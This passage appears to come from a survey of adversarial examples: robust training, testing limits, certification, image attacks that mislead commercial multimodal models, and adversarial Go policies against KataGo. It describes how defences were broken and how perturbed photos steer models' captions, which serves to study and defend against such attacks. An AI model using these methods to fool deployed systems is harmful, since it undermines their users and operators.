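Amini and colleagues took networks that had already been through adversarial training and, without training them further, added a filter before each activation function. The filter replaces any value close to its average over the training images with that average. If a value averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.1, then 2.06 becomes 2.0 but 2.3 stays as it is. They reason that fragile patterns survive adversarial training in a weakened form, as slight variations around the average. The filter raised the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed clean accuracy. But flattening small variations also flattens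 the gradient an attacker would follow, so some of the improvement could come from making the attack harder to run.

On ImageNet, the usual L∞ budget is half as large (4/255). *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack for its largest network, which lost about ten points of clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues raised the record from 59.56% to 62.12% with the same kind of filter, on a network with 78.80% clean accuracy. The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison has 91.0% clean accuracy.

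Reznik and colleagues give figures for the four robust classifiers they compared with people, all trained for the 4/255 budget.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

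The two largest networks are also the most robust, but the ResNet had a shorter training schedule, so the difference can't all be due to size. These results come from a sample of 1,000 images and could easily be two or three points too high or too low. The 62.3% for Swin-L is therefore not a new record. The network that scored 59.56% on RobustBench appears to be the same one, before Amini and colleagues added their filter.

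### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computing power could take this approach. They trained WideResNets, a common design for CIFAR-10, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E remains however large both become, though better synthetic images lower both E and B.

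According to the formula, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and training sets that were too small. With the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, about a point better than the older network with 267 million. Some of the progress therefore came from dividing computation better between network size and training data.

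The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the study's best network. On 25,000 of the processors then used for training large models, this would take roughly 3,000 years. The exact ceiling deserves little confidence, because the prediction extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks on one collection of small images. A safer conclusion is that the methods of 2024 would need an impractical amount of computing to improve much further.

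The researchers then tested whether people would do better. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people labelled the altered versions of these images, then the originals, and rated their confidence in each label as high or low. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the formula predicts.

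This human ceiling of about 90% is a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody tested them on the other 7,371 images. The 90% figure implies that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly, compared with about 89% of the originals. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and often unclear, so the attack explains only part of the gap between 90% and 100%.

Still, the 25-point drop means that many of the altered pictures no longer clearly show what their label says. The team also asked GPT-4 to label the set, then classed 727 of the pictures as invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and some of these pictures plainly show a different animal or object.

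This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks often alter what people see too. The standard test therefore becomes less fair as networks improve, because it marks answers wrong even when they match what the altered picture now shows. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so unfair test images do not explain why the network does worse than people.

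### Larger models and ordinary corruptions

Larger general-purpose vision models handle some kinds of altered image better than smaller ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 models on tests that include ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. Within the DINOv2 family, which has four sizes of model trained on the same 142 million images, the failure rate fell from 28.3% for the smallest to 19.3%, 11.4% and finally 9.6% for the largest. The last increase in size helped much less than the two before it.

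However, a lower failure rate on blurred photographs is weak evidence about the worst change an attacker could find, because this kind of damage is not aimed at the model. Random noise barely affected even the networks of 2013. Mądry and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks became somewhat better at withstanding the single-step attack as they grew.

### Commercial multimodal models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words, in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026). They altered 1,000 photographs so that models would describe a different, randomly chosen picture. They changed no color value in any pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They showed the same altered photographs to ten commercial models whose parameters they could not see.

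Because these models answer in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, the researchers judged the attack by comparing captions. Each model captioned the altered photograph and the picture it was meant to resemble. A language model then scored how similar the two captions were in meaning, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success for the attack. By this measure, the altered photographs misled the ten models 77.1% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3.

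The threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient, since a caption could pass by describing only the main part of the other scene. But captions rarely pass by accident. The weakest attack in the comparison succeeded only 0.6% of the time under the same rules. In a separate test with questions about photographs, average accuracy across six of the models fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions.

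The main tests allowed changes to the images up to four times the standard limit for ImageNet classifiers. Nie and colleagues also tried smaller changes on six of the models.

| Model | Misled at 8/255 | Misled at 12/255 | Misled at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
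| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 protects some models much more than others, but the attack still succeeded nearly half the time. These rates aren't comparable with the robust accuracies of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classifiers, because the attacker here had a harder task. It had to make the model describe one particular wrong scene, without access to the model's gradient. An attacker who could use the gradient, or who would accept any wrong description, would presumably succeed more often.

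More reasoning did not reliably lower the attacks' success rate when Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five settings, from no reasoning to extra-high effort. With GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. In one case, the model described the false scene only when it reasoned before answering. This is probably because the model reasons from what it has already taken from the image. If that is wrong, more reasoning may only make the wrong description more coherent.

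Extra reasoning may help a model more if its vision is already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helped a version of the multimodal model InternVL 3.5 that had first received adversarial training.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reports similar results for GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The altered images succeeded up to 97% of the time, and up to 93% when they were made without consulting the target model. These are best results, not averages, so they don't show that the October attack is stronger than the September one. The changes to a typical pixel were small. The paper reports a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means a root-mean-square change of at most about 8 brightness levels.

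The models in these two studies were built by different companies and were far larger than AlexNet, yet many of them made the same mistake on the same picture. If size and general ability were enough to remove the problem, these models should already have improved greatly, but they were still easy to mislead at these budgets, though their successors may do better.

### Robust to which changes?

The more hopeful of two readings of adversarial training's record is that networks are gradually learning to see as people do, and that higher scores are a sign of it. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most affect a robust network's loss match what people notice in the picture much better than the pixels that most affect an ordinary network's loss. When they changed an image step by step to make a robust network see another class, the images in between looked like plausible mixtures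 of the two classes. Salvatore and colleagues also got recognisable animals from the most robust networks and only static from less robust ones.

Tsipras and colleagues explain this by the choice of perturbations. They argue that people ignore all changes within the budget, so a network that learns to ignore them too becomes more like a person. But people do notice some of these changes, such as those in the invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues, which lie within the standard CIFAR-10 budget. The same group has preliminary evidence that such images also arise during training. When they do, the network learns to keep a label that no longer fits, which is the fault that Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated with digits.

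On a sceptical reading, a network becomes robust only to the changes it was trained on. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues supports this, because its accuracy under PGD dropped sharply just beyond the budget of 0.3 used in training. Any classifier must lose some accuracy by 0.5, where an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, but this network's accuracy dropped well before that point. Adversarial training also did not help ResNet-50 classify the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested still agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

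The robustness does extend to some other changes, mostly ones that disturb fine detail as the training perturbations do, so the sceptical claim is too strong if taken literally. The same MNIST network, trained only on L∞ perturbations, kept quite good accuracy under PGD attacks that allowed large L2 perturbations. Adversarial training also usually helped with the blurred and noisy medical images of Mouton and colleagues. But the robustness has not extended to unusual photographs of ordinary objects, where the network has to recognise the object from evidence it has rarely seen.

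Adversarial training does change what a network uses, as the hopeful reading holds, and the recognisable animals would be hard to explain otherwise. This is weaker evidence that more of the same training will remove the remaining errors. Each further point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 now takes a great deal of compute, and the perturbations allowed in training cover only a small part of what can go wrong with an image. The developer must choose those perturbations in advance, and an attacker can use others.

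## What testing can and cannot find

Developers cannot train a model against every possible change to an image, so they also test it before anyone relies on it. The usual test measures average accuracy on held-out images, but an attacker needs only one image that the model gets wrong. Researchers therefore also attack their own models, or try to prove that certain changes cannot alter a model's answer. But attacks can miss errors, and a proof applies only to the changes it describes.

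### The average image and the worst one nearby

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Because the clean accuracy was measured on 10,000 test images, the network's accuracy on new pictures from the same source should be within about half a percentage point of that figure, at 95% confidence.

The two figures are compatible because the first is an average over likely pictures, while the second depends on the worst picture near each test image, however unlikely that picture is. The test set contains the photographs but not slightly altered versions of them, so a model could misclassify an altered version of every photograph without lowering its test score.

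Adding random noise to an image samples its neighbours but finds very few adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network that labelled all of its MNIST training digits correctly. It still made no errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it misread every digit under perturbations chosen by their search, which averaged only 0.058. On test digits, similar networks made slightly more errors with the random noise (2.6% to 2.8%) than without it (about 2%). Even with a noise standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, accuracy was 51%.

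Random testing can miss adversarial examples partly because each picture has so many possible neighbours. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, it has up to 17 possible values, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 of them at random and the model labels every one correctly. If the true failure rate were 0.03%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.03%. But that rate would still allow about 3 × 10³⁷⁷⁶ failing pictures. Ten times as many draws, all labelled correctly, would only lower that limit to about 3 × 10³⁷⁷⁵.

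Random changes also rarely move the score far enough to change the answer. In the linear example with 150,528 inputs, the score would have to move about 180 times as far as a random change typically moves it.

### What errors under heavier noise predict

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be spread among ordinary images the way rational numbers are spread among the real numbers. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a real number picked at random is almost never rational. If adversarial examples were distributed this way, random testing would not reveal them.

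Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that nothing so strange is needed. In a linear classifier, the errors fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ in every number also has a standard deviation of σ in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary. So if a share μ of noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

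d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is again the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations, below which a share μ lies. It is negative for any μ below a half, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture when σ is 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the clean picture. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far, because nearly all of its noise goes in directions that don't affect the answer. Even a low error rate in heavy noise therefore implies an error very close to the clean picture.

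The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues checked how well it describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The formula was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

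The formula can also miss the nearest error. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The noise gave a fair estimate of the distance to the poodle region, but the indri region was much closer and lay in a different direction.

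For the noisy pictures themselves, a theorem connects the error rate to the distance to the nearest error. If any classifier, linear or not, mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Moving the errors beyond this distance from most noisy copies therefore requires lowering the error rate.

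Szegedy and colleagues' results on digits partly fit this account. A distortion of 0.058 in each of 784 numbers has a length of about 1.6. If the boundary were flat and that far away, noise of 0.1 would cross it about once in 10⁵⁹ draws, which is consistent with the network making no errors at that level. But when the noise rose to 0.3, the network misread 5% of the digits, far more than this calculation predicts. Either some digits lie much closer to an error than the average, or the boundary is not flat. In both cases, a tester who used heavier noise would have seen that something was wrong.

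Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing on images damaged in many ways, which also takes much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation. They tested 15 types of damage, including blur, fog and noise. Adversarial training improved the overall result on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under the most severe contrast change was only 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Testing only small perturbations would not have revealed this weakness.

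Researchers also found a failure by accident. An Inception v3 network trained on noisy pictures labelled 57% of the images correctly under the heaviest noise. On the publicly released copies of the same test, which were stored as compressed JPEG files, its accuracy was 10%. For one image, its label changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had chosen the change to fool the network.

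Another way to broaden testing, borrowed from software engineering, is to generate test pictures until they have exercised as much of the network as possible, for instance by making every unit active at least once. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes such methods. High coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected faults, but only weakly. Two pictures could be enough to switch each of 100 units on once and off once, yet those units have about 10³⁰ possible on-off combinations.

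Broader tests of this kind are good at exposing a network's fragility but poor at ruling it out. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstood small perturbations but did no better in random noise, so a network can gain one kind of robustness without the other.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

A more direct test is to attack the model, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

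Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that reported resistance to attackers with full access to the model but did not prove it. Seven of the methods relied mainly on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the original papers' perturbation limits. The table shows four of these methods.

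| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with an image generator | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

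The coarse coding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros, and so does 0.69. A slight change to a pixel therefore usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The errors still exist, and to find them Athalye and colleagues used the real code to compute the network's answer and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an error. Adversarial training without the coding keeps about 47% accuracy under the same limit on pixel changes, so adding the coding had made the network easier to fool.

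Randomly resizing a picture before classifying it hinders an attacker because a gradient computed for one random version does not match the next. The paper that proposed this defense dismissed a stronger attack over many random versions as "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random versions at each step and reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

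The original researchers had tested their defenses. Several had designed attacks specifically against their own defenses, and those attacks had failed. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. For example, a single large step may do better than many small ones, random search may find errors where PGD finds none, or success may stay below 100% even when the attacker can change the picture without limit. The coarse-coding paper contained such a sign. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, but the full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, while perturbations made on a different network cut it to 67%.

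Researchers then began to conclude that a defence was sound if it showed none of the signs on the list. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and found that the list misses some cases of gradient obfuscation, as Athalye and colleagues had warned it might.

Testing in noise would have helped here too. Ford and colleagues tested a range of defences that had already failed, including compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in random noise. A defence that really increased the distance to the nearest error should usually have improved it.

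### AutoAttack and the upper bound

An ordinary accuracy score can be too high or too low by chance, and a larger test set reduces this error. Accuracy measured under attack has an additional error that only makes the result look better, because every failure an attack finds is real, but a weak attack misses some. More test images do not reduce this error, since an attack that cannot follow a network's gradient will fail on a million images as it did on a thousand.

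A standard attack is needed because, when the designers of each defence chose and tuned their own attacks, the published scores depended partly on how well they did so. AutoAttack removes that choice, and it does not rely on gradients alone, so hiding the gradient is not enough to defeat it. Athalye and colleagues had also recommended combining attacks image by image, because the result of a single attack can overstate robustness. If two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the test images, reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the correct figure is zero because every image fails under one of the two.

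A fixed set of attacks makes scores comparable, but anyone designing a defence knows in advance which attacks it will face. Athalye and colleagues therefore also ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Even then, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness. The best CIFAR-10 network keeps 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, so at least a quarter of the test images fail, and there is no guarantee that any of the others would withstand a different attack.

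### Proofs

A proof can supply the lower bound on robust accuracy that testing cannot. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They then ran a program that searches for a proof that no permitted change alters the network's answer. It found no proof for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from near zero to 42%.

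They trained a second network of the same design, this time to make proofs easier. It kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the program proved 35.84% of the test images safe, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. But this training lowered clean accuracy from 73.55% to 53.69%.

One training method relies on a simple kind of proof that tracks the range of possible values through the network. Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.3 and each may change by 0.1, so they range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.2 to 0.4. If the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" equals twice the first input minus the second, the difference must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. Because it is always positive, no permitted change can make the network choose "dog" over "cat".

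But the ranges quickly become too wide because the method doesn't track how numbers are related. If a network subtracts the first input from itself, the result is always zero, but the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can make a safe network look unsafe. Melis and colleagues trained their network partly to keep the final ranges narrow, and used a slower program that gives tighter bounds for the final proofs.

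Another approach limits how much each layer can magnify a change. If no layer can magnify it, a perturbation of length 0.3 moves the output by at most 0.3. Ordinary networks have no such limit. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest possible magnification for each of AlexNet's eight layers, and the figures multiply to about 790,000, which is an upper bound for the whole network. With that bound, a class that led by 10 points would be guaranteed to win only against perturbations of length up to about 0.00001, far less than a change of one brightness level in a single pixel. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, though a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

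Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of up to two billion parameters in which no layer magnifies a change to its input. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to a given size would alter the label. It kept rising as the networks got wider, from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 ImageNet classes for L2 changes of up to 1.

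### Randomized smoothing

The most widely applicable method requires almost nothing of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, add random noise to many copies of an image, and let the classifier label each copy. The most common label becomes the answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, and they proved that its answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

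R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and pB is the share that get the runner-up.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If pA were 0.8 and pB were 0.2, R would be only 0.42.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced those shares, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the image towards that boundary by one standard deviation of the noise (0.5 here) lowers the winning share from 99% to about 91%, and moving it by two lowers the share to about 63%. At 2.33 standard deviations, a distance of 1.16, the share reaches 50% and the vote is tied. For any other classifier with the same starting shares, the winning share falls more slowly.

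Ford and colleagues used the same calculation for a different purpose. With σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 1%, their formula also gives 1.16. This is the distance at which to expect an error from the original classifier, and also the distance within which the vote's answer cannot change.

Random sampling can support a guarantee here because one failing copy hardly affects a vote. The tester needs only a good estimate of each label's share of the vote, not proof that no picture fails, which sampling could not provide for 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. There is a small risk that the guarantee is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. Sampling also limits the radius that can be guaranteed. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, and the tester accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of error, the largest radius the formula supports at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6.

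In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to remove most of the noise from each copy before it goes to the classifier. They also train the classifier on the generator's worst errors.

| Method | Images | Changes covered by the proof | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
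| Melis and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
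| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 79% | 64% |

The ImageNet figures for smoothing come from only 100 images, so they could easily be nine points too high or too low. They are still a large advance on 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at a length of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. For L2 changes of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports 78.2%, which is higher than any figure in the table.

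Progress under the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 has been much slower. The highest figure Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, from an older network with a specialised design. That is little more than half the accuracy the best network keeps under AutoAttack. The gap mainly reflects how much accuracy a network must still lose before anyone can prove much about it. It doesn't measure how many errors AutoAttack misses, because the two figures come from different networks.

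### What a proof leaves out

An attacker limited to an L2 length of 1.16 could change a single pixel value completely. Spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture, the same length allows a change of about three quarters of a brightness level in each. Changing every number by 4 levels, the usual L∞ limit for ImageNet, gives an L2 length of about 6.1. A certificate for 1.16 therefore covers only a small part of the changes allowed in the standard test.

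Everyday changes are larger still. If moving a photograph one pixel to the left alters a typical pixel value by 10 levels, the length of the change is about 15. A sticker or a patch of fog would usually produce a larger change, and the certificate does not cover any of these changes.

No one can extend the smoothing guarantee beyond R using the vote shares alone, because Cohen and colleagues proved that for every perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same shares would change its answer. To cover rotations or fog, a researcher has to define exactly what counts as a rotation or as fog and prove a new guarantee for it, which is possible only for changes that somebody has thought of.

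As Tramèr and colleagues showed with digits, a certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is right. The proof is equally valid for a photograph that the model mislabels. Certified accuracy doesn't count such images as correct, because the tester knows the true labels, but those labels aren't available when the model is in use.

A proof covers the worst case within the stated distance of one picture. But the 64% in the table is an average over test images, and the share could be lower on pictures from another camera or country. Certification has one practical advantage here, because a user can compute the radius for each new picture and be suspicious of those with a small radius.

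### Two senses of "unforeseeable"

Adversarial examples could fairly be called unforeseeable in 2013, when they surprised the researchers who found them, but their existence is now predictable. Anyone in the field would expect PGD to find an error close to almost every test image, even for an ordinary image network with an excellent test score. They could also roughly estimate the distance from the network's errors on noisy images.

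People still mostly cannot predict which inputs a model will get wrong. Without running an attack, no one could have identified the pattern of faint changes that made a model label a panda as an indri. Someone with access to the model can find such a pattern in moments, but finding one doesn't reveal all the others, and correcting the model's answer on that picture fixes only one of a huge number of failures. Certification is a partial exception because it can identify a region that contains no inputs the model gets wrong.

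Researchers often find it just as hard to guess which kinds of change will cause errors. Ford and colleagues expected their network to make errors in heavy noise, but they found it "particularly surprising" how much further its accuracy fell when the same noisy pictures were saved as compressed files. The effect was easy to test for once they had seen it, and they advised other researchers to watch for it.

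A low failure rate is useful when a model's inputs are chosen without regard to its weaknesses, as most photographs are. An insurer can likewise price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn, because fires aren't aimed at its customers. The rate is much less useful against an attacker who can search for inputs that fail and submit only those. The model will then be wrong every time, whatever its average failure rate.

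## How far the lesson reaches beyond altered images

People often conclude from adversarial examples that learned systems in general have serious failures their tests do not reveal. The argument has five steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

1. Image classifiers with high test scores get some inputs wrong that are very close to ones they get right. Researchers have measured this repeatedly since 2013.
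2. Tests on held-out images do not reveal these failures. Researchers have measured this too.
3. The cause is something that most learned systems share, such as training on a small sample of the possible inputs, and not something peculiar to pictures. This is largely an extrapolation, since researchers still disagree about the cause.
4. Other learned systems therefore have such failures too. There are measurements for the kinds of system that researchers have attacked, including malware detectors and speech recognisers. For the rest, this is an extrapolation.
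5. Some of these failures will occur in use and do serious harm. This is almost entirely an extrapolation, and it depends on where a system's inputs come from.

Every learned system fails on something, so failures are interesting only if they are severe and fairly easy to find, even in an otherwise excellent system. Programs that play the board game Go are a good test. They are far stronger than any person, so a general lack of skill can't explain their failures. The rules of the game also determine who has won, whereas an image counts as misclassified only because people would label it differently.

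### Go programs that lose to a weak strategy

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

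The team trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters or gradient, and it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. The win was close to a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

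The team then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The attacker nevertheless loses to human amateurs. KataGo's network typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

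A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

The attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. These rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs should not win any games against them. People have since used the ring strategy to beat several other programs. The weakness seems widespread, although the exact moves that exploit it differ between programs.

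### Attempts to repair the Go programs

From December 2022, the KataGo team started 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after about 50% more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

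Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two more. They alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. They then trained attackers against each defence. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues, for comparison.

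| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two kinds of retraining made KataGo harder to beat, since the attacker had done better against the unrepaired network even when that network searched fifteen times as much. After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation still won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%.

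KataGo's network from December 2023 had a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, a new ring attack won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another attack, which used no ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring. KataGo had many examples to learn from, but what it learned about one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to other kinds. The transformer's losses suggest that convolutional networks are not the cause of this weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. If they are right, the Go results are weaker evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

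The problem may also be the amount of computation needed to find attacks. Learning to withstand any one attack took little computation, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work.

The latest network they tested is from May 2024, and more recent news does not show whether KataGo still has the weakness. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to the Chinese outlet 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so the match did not test the ring strategy.

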